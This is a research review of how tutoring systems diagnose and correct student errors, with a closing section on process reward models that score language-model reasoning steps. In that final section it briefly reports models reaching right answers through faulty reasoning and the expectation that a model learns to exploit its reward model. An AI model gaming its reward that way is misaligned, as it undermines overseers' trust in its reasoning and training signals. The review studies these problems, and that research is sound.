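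Some of the work on the constraints was also wasted. Twelve constraints forbid inconsistent entries, such as choosing a z statistic and then giving a value for t. When the builders later wrote the rules, they couldn't think of any plausible reasoning that would lead a student to make these errors.

### The dispute over explanations

Kodaganallur and colleagues mainly object that a violated constraint often reveals too little about the student's thinking. Mitrovic and colleagues had compared the two methods on an isosceles triangle lying on its side, with only one of its equal angles at the bottom of the drawing. That angle is 65°, and the student has to find the other bottom angle, which is 180° − 65° − 65° = 50°. A student who assumes that the two bottom angles are always equal will answer 65°.

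A model-tracing tutor can have a buggy rule for this assumption. The corresponding constraint is relevant when the student gives another angle the same size as a known base angle, and it requires that other angle to be a base angle too. Mitrovic and colleagues write that the constraint catches the same error as the buggy rule. Kodaganallur and colleagues agree, but argue that it can't support the same explanation. A tutor with the buggy rule can warn the student not to rely on how the triangle is drawn, but the violated constraint only shows that the student has matched the wrong pair of angles.

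They dealt with this problem in their own tutor by adding what they call buggy constraints. Students often calculate the standard deviation of a sample by dividing by n, the number of observations, instead of n − 1. For the sample 2, 4, 6, the correct answer is 2, and dividing by n gives about 1.63. A constraint that requires the correct value treats 1.63 like any other wrong answer. A buggy constraint requires that the answer not be the result of dividing by n. Only a student who answers 1.63 violates it, so the tutor can explain that mistake.

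A buggy constraint can also reject correct work. If every observation in the sample is the same, both formulas give 0, and the tutor will mark a correct answer wrong. A designer can prevent this by making the constraint relevant only when the two formulas give different results.

Mitrovic and Ohlsson (2006) disputed many of Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal's observations and conclusions in *A Critique of Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal*. They consider buggy constraints a misunderstanding of the method because constraints are meant to encode correct knowledge, a view they repeated in 2015. In *An Assessment of Constraint-Based Tutors*, Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal rejected the critique and assessed constraint-based modelling more generally.

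This is partly a disagreement over definitions. In nearly every correct solution, the standard deviation differs from the value one gets by dividing by n, so the buggy constraint does state something correct. But nobody would think to include it without knowing that students mistakenly divide by n, and Ohlsson wanted to avoid having to find that out. The fraction constraint, with its false alarm repaired, is a borderline case because it expresses a general principle but also treats a particular numerator as a sign of a particular mistake.

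The practical question is whether students learn more from an explanation of their own mistake or of the principle they broke. Ohlsson argues for constraints on the assumption that students who break the same principle need the same help. Kodaganallur and colleagues show that a tutor can distinguish between such students, but not that it should. The developers of the model-tracing tutors had themselves mostly stopped diagnosing misconceptions by 2000. Comparing the two pairs of tutors could not settle the question, because the comparisons covered how the tutors were built and what help they could offer, not how much students learned from them.

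Kodaganallur and colleagues have a stronger case on errors of planning. A beginner may see that $78,560 is more than $78,000 and conclude that the area is rich enough, without testing whether the difference could be due to chance. A buggy planning rule can recognise this shortcut. In principle, constraints can also govern the order of steps, and their tutor has one that forbids drawing a sample before stating the hypotheses. But they argue that a designer who wrote enough of these constraints would in effect be building a model-tracing tutor. Mitrovic and Ohlsson see less of a conflict, since they found that constraints on sequences of steps were necessary in practice to catch all student errors.

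Kodaganallur and colleagues also argue that constraints only work when the solution contains enough information. An SQL query has many parts to check, but the answer to a hypothesis test is only "reject" or "do not reject". From that answer alone, a tutor can determine whether the student is right but can't explain what went wrong. They therefore made students enter intermediate results, such as the sample mean and the choice of test, and regard this as a departure from the constraint-based method. They claim that model tracing doesn't have this limitation, but their model-tracing tutor used the same interface and the same intermediate results. If a student entered only "reject", that tutor would have little basis for determining which of many correct and faulty lines of reasoning the student had followed.

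## When should errors be corrected, how finely, and with how much explanation?

Finding out which kind of correction teaches students more requires changing how a tutor responds to errors and then testing the students. Researchers have varied how much work the tutor responds to at once, how soon it responds and how much it explains.

### Why smaller units should help

VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (ITS are intelligent tutoring systems), measures granularity by the number of inferences a student makes between chances to interact with the tutor. An answer-based tutor responds only to the final answer, and a step-based tutor responds to each line or entry. A substep-based tutor can also discuss the reasoning behind a step, usually in a typed dialogue, and a human tutor can interrupt at any point.

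In one of VanLehn's examples, 40% of the apples in a basket have worms and 25% are rotten, and the two are independent. The student has to find the chance that a randomly chosen apple has a worm but is not rotten, which is 0.4 × 0.75, or 30%.

If a student answers 10%, an answer-based tutor can mark it wrong, but the student then has to search the whole solution for the error. The student might have misread the question, left out the "no" when writing the event in symbols, or forgotten to turn 25% into 75%. In VanLehn's dialogue, the student writes the event as "worm and rot", and a human tutor immediately says to check the "rot". The student has only one short expression to search and corrects it at once.

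If a student makes n inferences between two interactions, feedback that says only "wrong" leaves up to n places to look for the mistake. Longer chains are also more likely to contain a mistake. A student who gets each inference right 95% of the time, independently, will get a chain of 12 right 54% of the time and a chain of three right 86% of the time. Hints should also work better on short chains. A hint may prompt the student to make two or three inferences, which can be enough to complete a step but not to reach a distant answer.

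By this argument, substep-based tutors should teach better than step-based ones, and human tutors should teach best. Many researchers believed this, partly because Benjamin Bloom had estimated in 1984 that human tutoring could raise scores by two standard deviations.

### The plateau

VanLehn's review of the evidence, also from 2011, compared every pair of tutoring types. In this table, an effect is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

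| Comparison | Number of effects | Average effect | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based over no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 | 40% |
| Step-based over no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Substep-based over no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Human over no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Step-based over answer-based | 2 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Substep-based over answer-based | 6 | 0.32 | 33% |
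| Human over answer-based | 1 | −0.04 | 0% |
| Substep-based over step-based | 11 | 0.16 | 0% |
| Human over step-based | 10 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Human over substep-based | 5 | −0.12 | 0% |

If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.31 moves an average student from the 50th to the 62nd percentile, and an effect of 0.76 or 0.79 moves the student to about the 78th. Human tutors were much less effective than Bloom had estimated, and step-based tutors nearly matched them. Students learn more when the unit shrinks from a whole answer to a step, but shrinking it further adds little, which VanLehn calls an interaction plateau.

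In the 11 direct comparisons, substep-based tutors did slightly better on average than step-based tutors, but none of the differences was significant. Substep-based tutors look much worse when each type is compared with no tutoring, at 0.40 against 0.76. But those averages come from studies with different subjects and students, and "no tutoring" could mean different things in each, so subtracting one average from the other is risky. The direct comparisons are better evidence, and they suggest that dialogue about substeps neither helps much nor does harm.

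The same caution applies to the advantage of steps over answers. Subtracting the averages gives 0.45, and the direct comparisons give a similar 0.40, but there were only two, and only one was significant. In its *Plateau study*, the research centre LearnLab knew of no experiment that had compared a human tutor, an intelligent tutoring system and computer-aided instruction with one another. The evidence that tutoring stops improving below the step is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it improves between the answer and the step.

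A later meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), covered 50 evaluations and found a median effect of 0.66, close to VanLehn's figure for step-based tutors. The effect depended heavily on whether the evaluators used a standardised test or one written locally. A local test is more likely to match what the tutor teaches, so differences between the averages from different studies may partly reflect differences in the tests.

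### Dialogue with the same content

A tutor that holds a dialogue may also give students more information than one that displays a text, so researchers have to keep the information the same to test the effect of granularity alone.

VanLehn describes four experiments with the physics tutor Andes that tried to do this. When a student made a conceptual error, Andes displayed an explanation about a paragraph long. Another version, Andes-Atlas, led the student through the same points by asking questions. For example, Andes explained that an object whose velocity isn't changing has no acceleration, while Andes-Atlas asked what acceleration measures and then what the acceleration must be if the velocity stays the same.

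The dialogue did better in the first experiment, but the researchers had not properly matched its content to the text. In the other three experiments, which had 26, 21 and 12 students, the dialogue made no significant difference twice and did slightly worse once. Even with 26 students in two equal groups, a true difference would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected, so these three experiments can't rule out a modest benefit from dialogue.

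*When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) reports seven further experiments on physics explanations. Students answered a "why" question with a short essay, and the tutor identified steps that were wrong or missing. A human tutor or one of two dialogue programs then discussed each one with the student, or a simpler program displayed an explanation. The researchers wrote these explanations by turning one program's dialogues into monologues.

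In most cases, students who had a dialogue did not learn reliably more than students who read the explanations. Dialogue helped a great deal only when students who had never taken college physics studied material written for students who had. VanLehn and colleagues give an example from biology that suggests why. A tutor explaining the heartbeat asks how many chambers the heart has, and the student asks what a chamber is. The tutor can explain the word before going on, but a student reading a text that doesn't define it will stop following at that point.

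Earlier studies show a similar pattern when grouped by what the comparison students did. Students with an interactive tutor usually learned more than students who only read a text or watched a demonstration, but usually no more than students who read explanations and also tried to answer questions. In one experiment, Evens and Michael had students predict how medical events would affect the heart and circulation. A program responded to wrong predictions with either a written explanation or a dialogue, and the two groups gained about the same. In another experiment, students with expert human tutors learned more than students who read a textbook with the same content but made no predictions.

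This suggests that much of the benefit of tutoring comes from attempting the work and finding out what was wrong with it. In one exception, a study by Craig and colleagues, students who watched a computer tutor give a lecture learned as much as students it tutored.

Students who talk more during tutoring tend to learn more, but this may be because keen students do more of both. Chi and colleagues tested whether talking itself helps by training tutors to prompt students instead of explaining. After the training, students did most of the talking but learned no more than the same tutors' earlier students.

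A tutor's actions between steps can still affect learning. Cordillera, a physics tutor, asks conceptual questions while students work through a calculation. For example, it asks whether a rock's kinetic energy reveals the direction of its velocity. VanLehn reports that Cordillera's students scored 0.50 standard deviations higher on conceptual problems than students who used Andes and discussed the concepts afterwards. The two groups did equally well on calculations.

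In another experiment, researchers used data from earlier Cordillera sessions to train a policy for when the tutor should ask for a step and when it should supply one. Students taught under this policy gained 0.84 standard deviations more than students whose tutor chose at random. The steps were the same size for both groups, so how a tutor uses a step can affect learning even if smaller units add little.

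### Four versions of the LISP tutor

The LISP tutor gave researchers a way to vary the timing of feedback while keeping the exercises and the explanations the same. Anderson and colleagues report a comparison of four versions over five lessons, from introductory exercises to recursion:

| Version | When the student finds out about an error | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | At once, with a message, and has to correct it before going on | 55% |
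| Error flagging | At once, because the code turns bold, but the message and correction can wait | 55% |
| Feedback on demand | On asking, when the tutor explains the first error in the code | 58% |
| No feedback | On asking, but learns only whether the whole solution is right | 43% |

The three groups with feedback did not differ significantly in their scores, but all scored reliably higher than the group without it. The timing of feedback affected speed more than scores. Students with immediate feedback finished fastest, followed by those with error flagging and then those with feedback on demand. Students without feedback took three times as long as those with immediate feedback and left 25% of the exercises unsolved.

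The scores fit Anderson and colleagues' view that the unsolved exercises explain the whole difference. The three groups with feedback solved every exercise and averaged 56% on the tests. Students without feedback solved three quarters of the exercises. If they learned as much from each exercise they solved as the other groups did, and nothing from the rest, they would be expected to score 42%. They scored 43%. This check is rough because the exercises they failed to solve were probably harder than average, and solving them may have taught more.

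Students using the "no feedback" version could check whether a finished solution worked, so it was in effect an answer-based tutor. The experiment is therefore also evidence about how fine-grained feedback should be. Knowing which part of a program was wrong mostly saved students time, but it also helped some of them solve exercises they could not have solved otherwise.

Even the saving in time may disappear when students can solve the exercises anyway. Corbett and Anderson (1990), in *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program*, tested four similar versions on 55 students, using only the first two lessons, whose exercises most students could eventually solve without help. The versions did not differ significantly in test scores or in time per exercise, which averaged between 3.9 and 4.6 minutes.

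In that experiment, students given immediate feedback got 83% of steps right the first time they needed a particular rule, compared with about 60% in the other groups. But they took 19 seconds per correct step, while the others took 12 to 16. They may have been more careful because the tutor interrupted every mistake. Their test scores don't suggest that they learned the rules any better.

### Whether students ask for feedback

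Feedback on demand works only if students ask for it, and they often don't. In the two-lesson experiment, only 3 of the 11 students with on-demand feedback asked the tutor to check their code. In the longer experiment, students waited until they had a complete draft before asking in 90% of exercises. Students whose errors turned bold corrected them immediately 80% of the time, although they were free to go on.

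One reason may be that students without feedback don't realise how much they have got wrong. In the two-lesson experiment, students with immediate feedback rated the difficulty of the exercises 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, while those without feedback rated the same exercises 2.8. Students without feedback also gave the highest ratings for how well they had learned the material, but these ratings had a correlation of only 0.24 with their test scores, compared with 0.52 for students with immediate feedback.

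The test scores of students with less feedback also depended more on their ability, which Corbett and Anderson judged from tests later in the course. Each extra point on the later tests went with 1.27 extra points on the first test for students without feedback, compared with 0.68 for students with immediate feedback. The groups averaged about 14 students, so these estimates are imprecise, but it makes sense that abler students can find more errors unaided.

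Anderson's group originally had a reason to prefer immediate feedback. Their theory, ACT, held that people learn rules from their memory of solving a problem, so a long detour would leave the learner with more to piece together. In a later version, people learn from the finished solution, so it shouldn't matter when they corrected their errors. The LISP results fit this version but aren't an independent test of it, because the group had already found in the 1980s that delaying feedback didn't affect test scores.

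### Letting students see what goes wrong

Some researchers argue that immediate feedback deprives students of practice in finding their own errors. Errors need not harm learning. Metcalfe (2024) reviews memory studies in which people usually remembered the right answer better if they had first given a wrong one, provided someone then corrected them.

In 2005, Mathan and Koedinger tested a tutor that lets students make certain reasonable mistakes and then guides them in finding the cause. *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems*, by Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues, describes the experiment, in which temporary office workers learned to write spreadsheet formulas.

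Suppose cell B2 contains an hourly wage of $10, and cells A3 and A4 contain two workers' hours, 20 and 30. To calculate the first worker's pay, a student enters A3 × B2 in cell B3 and gets the correct answer, $200. The student then copies the formula to the cell below. The spreadsheet moves both references down by one row, so the formula becomes A4 × B3 and multiplies the second worker's 30 hours by the first worker's pay. The result is $6,000 instead of $300. Writing B$2 in the original formula would have kept the reference on row 2.

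One version of the tutor corrected the formula as soon as the student entered it. The other let the student copy it, see the $6,000 and try to work out what had happened, with hints about why the reference had moved. Each student used one version for nearly three hours. On problems like the ones they had practised, students who saw the consequences of their errors scored 88%, and students who were corrected at once scored 79%. On new kinds of problem a week later, the first group scored 74% and the second 60%.

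The two versions differed in more than timing, because only one gave students hints for diagnosing a formula that had already failed. Koedinger and colleagues suspect that delay without this guidance would not have produced the gains. The LISP tutor's feedback-on-demand version offers some support for this. Its students could run into their own errors but got no special help in analysing them, and they scored no better. Koedinger and colleagues also warn that the method may not work where errors are harder to notice or understand. A formula that pays a worker $6,000 instead of $300 is obviously wrong, but a wrong line in a proof may look fine.

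The benefit of studying errors may also take time to appear. In The Learning Scientists' *Learning Math from Errors*, students who studied worked examples containing mistakes did no better than students who solved problems on an immediate test, but did better a week later. An experiment that tests students only at the end of a lesson could miss this benefit.

### What explanations add

Anderson and colleagues also compared a LISP tutor that explained errors with one that only marked them wrong. The explanations helped students during the exercises. Students who received them made errors on 15% of steps and corrected 65% of those errors on the first attempt, compared with 22% and 38% for students who didn't. Over 100 steps, a student with explanations would therefore make about 5 errors that took more than one attempt to correct, and a student without them about 14.

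The difference did not last. On a quiz immediately after the exercises, students scored 90% with explanations and 91% without them. On the final exam, they scored 76% with explanations and 80% without. Neither difference was significant. Explanations could have raised the exam scores more than the quiz scores, which were already high. Students who had not received explanations complained about the tutor even though they had learned as much.

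In Jean McKendree's first experiment with the geometry tutor, explanations also helped students get through the exercises faster but had no lasting benefit. McKendree then rewrote the messages to fit the particular problems more closely. In the second experiment, students who received the new messages progressed faster and did better on the final test. McKendree found that the messages had filled gaps in their knowledge of geometry. Without them, some students had finished the exercises while still misunderstanding the material.

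Other evidence suggests that making the messages longer is not what helped. In a study of the algebra tutor by Lewis, students did slightly better with terse messages than with longer ones in more natural English, but the difference was not significant. Anderson and colleagues note that designers like to write long messages because these make the tutor seem intelligent, whereas students want to get on with the problem.

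Marking errors without explaining them can work badly when students can guess. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, describes a review led by Van der Kleij in which simply marking answers wrong was the worst form of computer feedback. In some cases, students who received it did worse than students who received no feedback. Many of them clicked on other answers until the computer accepted one. A student writing a LISP program has many more possible next steps and can't get far by guessing, which may be why marks alone did less harm there.

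A tutor can also ask students to explain a correct step. Koedinger and colleagues describe an experiment with a geometry tutor in which one group had to name the theorem behind each step, and the tutor checked their choice. Because this took time, they solved only half as many problems as students who did not have to give reasons. On the final test, they found angles equally well and justified their answers better. They were also better at recognising when a diagram didn't give enough information, which students can't do reliably if they assume that angles are equal because they look equal. In another experiment, students who were asked to type explanations but got no feedback on them mostly ignored the request.

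### Explaining the error or teaching the method again

Tutors that diagnose bugs depend on the assumption that explaining a student's particular error helps. Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues (1989) tested this in *Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students*. Some students received remediation aimed at the error the program had diagnosed, while others were only taught the correct method again. Both approaches worked better than no tutoring, but neither was clearly better than the other.

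The student who turned 2x + 4 = 9 into 2x = 13 shows how this could happen. A tutor can point out that the 4 should have changed sign and then show the correct step, or just explain that one subtracts 4 from both sides. Either way, the student is given the same correct step, and comparing it with 2x = 13 may be enough to reveal the mistake.

The result could also mean that the diagnoses were not good enough to help. Moore and Sleeman had found that students often rejected PIXIE's account of their errors, and VanLehn had found that many students' bugs change. If a student has already switched to another bug, an explanation of the old one may be useless. The experiment shows that diagnosis added little in practice, but not whether an accurate diagnosis of a stable bug would help more.

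Research on human tutors gives diagnosis little more support. VanLehn's summary of about 20 studies found strong evidence that tutors help by giving hints and feedback, but only weak evidence that they help by diagnosing errors in detail.

### Feedback on correct steps

Students may also need feedback on steps they got right. In *The effect of positive feedback in a constraint-based intelligent tutoring system*, Mitrovic, Ohlsson and Barrow (2013) added such feedback to SQL-Tutor, which had previously responded only to errors. Students who used the new version learned twice as fast as those who used the old one.

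Mitrovic and colleagues suggest that positive feedback helps because students are often unsure of correct steps. A student who hesitantly guesses a step correctly may not use it again unless someone confirms it. They recommend that the tutor explain why the step was right in this situation, describe it in terms of the underlying concept, and say how it changed the solution. Suppose a student has to list products costing from 10 to 20 and hesitantly adds a lower price limit. The tutor could point out that the request sets a minimum price, that the new condition filters the rows by price, and that the query now leaves out products costing less than 10.

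The new version of SQL-Tutor gave students both confirmation and extra explanation, so comparing it with the old one can't show which helped. Positive feedback might also add less to tutors that already let students know, without explanation, which steps are right. Andes turns every correct step green, and a student using the immediate-feedback LISP tutor can infer that a step is right when the tutor doesn't interrupt. SQL-Tutor waits until a student submits a query, so the student can write several uncertain steps without knowing which were right.

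The size of the unit also matters less for positive feedback than for negative feedback. If a tutor accepts a ten-step solution, the student can usually assume that all ten steps were right, but if the tutor rejects it, the student knows only that at least one was wrong. The assumption can still fail, because a student who solves 2 + 3x = 5 by first adding 2 and 3 gets the right answer, x = 1, by a wrong step.

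### Why the results differ

Anderson and colleagues explain the difference between the LISP and geometry results by how much practice students got. In the LISP course, students solved enough problems to reach a high level with or without explanations, so the explanations could only save time. In the geometry experiment, everyone solved a fixed number of problems in about the same time, so better messages could raise scores. This account also fits the comparison of the four LISP tutors, in which the students who scored lower were the ones who had not solved every exercise.

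The amount of practice can't be the whole explanation. McKendree's first set of messages helped students through the geometry exercises but produced no lasting benefit, so the content of the messages must have mattered too. The amount of practice also doesn't explain the spreadsheet results very well, because both versions of that tutor helped students arrive at correct formulas. The students who did better had also practised working out why a wrong formula failed, which may have taught them how cell references work.

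Some of the other differences probably depend on what students already know. Dialogue helped most when the material was too advanced for the students reading it. *Does Student Learning Rate Depend on Feedback Type and Prior Knowledge?* cites a study by Sychev and colleagues in which students who began with a weaker understanding gained more from explanatory feedback. Students who can work out the missing reasoning themselves have less need for a tutor to explain it.

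This may also be why the plateau begins at the step. Designers choose steps that students would normally write down, and most students may be able to find a mistake within one. If so, the best unit size varies by student. A beginner may need help with a single line that a more advanced student could repair after seeing it marked wrong, and averaging their results would hide the benefit to the beginner.

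McKendree's success is harder to reconcile with Sleeman and colleagues' finding that explaining a student's error worked no better than reteaching. Perhaps McKendree's messages supplied knowledge the students lacked, whereas an explanation of an algebra bug mostly tells students which move to avoid. But the experiments also differed in subject, message quality and what the comparison group received. Testing this possibility would require a single experiment in which students with the same diagnosed error received either an explanation of the error, the principle behind the correct step, or a repeat of the original lesson.

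## How are the reasoning steps of language models judged and rewarded?

The designers of a tutoring system write down what they know about a subject as rules or constraints, whereas a process reward model (PRM) learns to score reasoning steps from labelled examples. Lightman and colleagues built an influential PRM in 2023. Many later developers have kept the basic procedure and looked for cheaper labels.

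### Training a model to score steps

Lightman and colleagues trained the model that wrote the solutions to start each step on a new line, so that the steps would be easy to separate. Most models divide their solutions less consistently. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some solutions had line breaks between fragments too short to be complete thoughts, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph. They removed the breaks and had a language model insert new ones between complete steps. Where the breaks fall matters because a PRM gives each paragraph one score, even if the paragraph contains both a correct inference and a wrong one.

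Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark each step of a solution positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step is valid but may be misleading or make no progress. The labellers knew the correct final answer but didn't see a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one method. The resulting public dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems.

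Labelling obvious mistakes does little to improve a PRM, so the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these solutions. In smaller experiments, the researchers estimated that selecting solutions this way made each label 2.6 times as useful.

Suppose a solution has K labelled steps. Let yᵢ be 1 if step i is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let rᵢ be the PRM's estimate of the probability that it is correct. Training adjusts the PRM's weights to reduce the loss:

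L = −Σ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)], summed over the K steps

If a process reward model (PRM) gives a step a 0.9 probability of being correct and the step is correct, that step adds about 0.11 to the loss. If the step is wrong, it adds about 2.30, so the PRM's confident mistakes have the most influence on its training.

### Choosing solutions and rewarding steps

A trained PRM can improve a model's answers without changing the model. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N solutions, the PRM scores their steps, and a program combines each solution's step scores and picks the solution with the highest total score. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. One can also take the lowest score, on the principle that a solution is only as good as its weakest step:

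| Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps at 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Three steps at 0.99 and one at 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The product penalises long solutions, so it ranks the ten-step solution below the one with a doubtful step, while the minimum ranks it above. The two methods performed almost equally well for Lightman and colleagues. When their PRM picked from 1,860 solutions to each problem, its choice had the correct answer for 78.2% of the problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

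In reinforcement learning, the step scores become rewards. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave a small model, Mistral-7B, a reward at the end of every step. The model's accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when a reward model scored only the whole solution. On competition problems, it rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3%.

After this training, the PRM was of little use for choosing among the model's solutions to competition problems. Picking the solution the PRM scored highest gave 41.1% accuracy, while taking the most common answer gave 42.3%. Wang and colleagues think the model had become too strong for the PRM that trained it. If so, developers would have to keep improving the PRM as the model improves.

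### The first comparisons

In the 2022 experiment by Uesato and colleagues, the model rewarded for final answers reached a larger share of its right answers through faulty reasoning than the model that imitated human solutions. In one problem, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the right answer, 12.

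Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models to choose among solutions. One learned from human labels on steps, and the other learned only whether each solution's final answer was right. They used both to select solutions by the model that imitated people:

| How they selected the solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
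| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The outcome reward model did almost as well as the PRM at avoiding faulty reasoning, although it was not trained on step labels. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where bad reasoning may do less harm to the outcome.

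Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder problems. Their process reward model (PRM) chose correct answers more often than an outcome reward model, and its lead grew as there were more solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

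The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They labelled the same solutions in three ways, with the large PRM's labels for each step, its labels for whole solutions, or a check of the final answer. Step labels worked best at every dataset size. The advantage shrank when there were few labels, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final-answer accuracy. Lightman and colleagues tested only how well reward models select solutions, and did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions.

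### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, so Wang and colleagues estimated labels automatically. To label a step, their program cuts the solution off after that step and has a language model complete it several times. If 6 of 8 completions, called rollouts, reach the correct answer, the soft label is 6/8, or 0.75. The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds, so here it is 1. The method needs only the correct final answer to each problem, and they used it to label about 440,000 solutions.

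A rollout label measures how likely this particular model is to succeed from this point, which researchers call the value of the partial solution. A faulty step can have a high value, and a correct step can have a low one. These cases are illustrative:

| Step | Correct? | Successful rollouts | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3x = 20 becomes 3x = 18 | Yes | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 3x = 5 becomes 5x = 5 | No | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
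| 2 + 3x = 20 becomes 5x = 20, and one rollout notices the mistake | No | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| A sound first step on a problem the model can't finish | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the student's bug leads to x = 1, which happens to be right, so every rollout rewards the bug. Running more rollouts would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

More rollouts can make hard labels less accurate. If a model recovers from a faulty step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one rollout succeeds is 34% with four rollouts and 57% with eight. When Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with their own judgments of 160 steps, the labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts and less accurate with more. The steps came from grade-school problems, which a good model can usually finish if the work so far is sound.

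Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained process reward models (PRMs) on three kinds of labels. They tested whether each PRM could find the first error in a solution, on *ProcessBench* problems, and whether it could pick a correct answer from eight solutions. The error-finding score is the harmonic mean of a PRM's accuracy on faulty solutions and on sound ones, so a PRM that accepts every solution scores 0.

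| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Finding the first error | Correct answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another language model's judgment | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels had the least data but was the best of the three at finding errors. It was the worst at picking answers, although the differences in the last column are small. Best-of-N selection counts a solution as a success whenever its answer is right, so a PRM can score lower for rejecting bad reasoning. None of the three PRMs beat taking the most common answer, which scored 66.2%.

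The results also varied with difficulty as one would expect if rollouts measure value. On grade-school problems, the PRM trained on rollouts scored 74.0 at finding errors, while the PRM trained on human labels scored 68.2. On the hardest olympiad problems, the rollout-trained PRM scored 19.8 and the other scored 44.3. A model that often fails to reach the right answer from a correct step will produce many misleading labels.

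The meaning of the scores also affects how they should be combined. Suppose the values after the four steps of a solution are 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Their product is about 0.19, although the solution has reached the right answer. Each value already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked better for PRMs trained on rollouts, but a PRM used that way judges outcomes. Several publicly available PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

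They improved the labels by keeping only solutions for which the rollouts and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, yet a PRM trained on this subset found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Other researchers try to get more from a small number of step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combined such labels with labels on final answers, and *ProcessBench* scores rose by 9.2%. A PRM trained on far more step labels still had the best overall score in that comparison.

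### Judges that write a critique first

An ordinary PRM reads a solution and outputs numbers. A critique-writing judge is a language model that works through the solution in words before giving a verdict. It can follow written instructions about what counts as an error, and it can do more computation on difficult steps. *R-PRM* (2025) applies this idea by having a PRM reason about each step before scoring it.

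Developers can train such a judge without labelling steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded judges only for the right final verdict on a solution, and they still became better at locating the first error. Uesato and colleagues found something similar with their outcome reward model. The judges improved less when assessing agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions, with average gains of 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points for the three judges. An agent may fail because it never looked something up, and then no single step is clearly wrong.

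A judge trained only on verdicts may also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore had a second model compare the judge's written analysis with an expert's, and rewarded the judge for how closely the two agreed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had used a related method for its 2025 model DeepSeekMath-V2. A judge graded each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and another model checked whether the faults the judge described were real. The grades served as rewards for the model that wrote the proofs.

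DeepSeek's grades have features of both outcome and process supervision. The model gets one reward for the whole proof, as in outcome supervision, but there is no final answer to check, so the grade has to depend on the reasoning.

### When step rewards beat outcome rewards

DeepSeek's earlier model R1 learned much of its reasoning from rewards for correct final answers. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek gave three reasons for not using a process reward model (PRM). Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, DeepSeek expected the model to learn to exploit the PRM. It still considered PRMs useful for ranking solutions, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

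The case for step rewards is strongest when any of many steps could have caused a failure. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), learning to verify n-step chains takes more examples with outcome labels than with step labels, by a factor that grows like n/ln n, if the steps aren't redundant. For 20-step chains, the measured ratio was 6.7.

Other theoretical work seems to favour outcome labels. According to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) showed that outcome labels can match step labels up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps, if the training data cover the possible moves well enough. This doesn't contradict the factor of 6.7, because n/ln n grows more slowly than n. A developer who has to pay for nearly seven times as many examples may still prefer step labels.

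The 2026 paper also finds that outcome labels can be exponentially worse when a solution counts as a success only if every step succeeds. Suppose a beginner has an even chance of getting each of 20 steps right. Only about one attempt in a million will succeed, so almost every attempt gets the same label of 0, whether it failed at the first step or the last. Proofs are close to this case, since one serious error can invalidate the whole argument.

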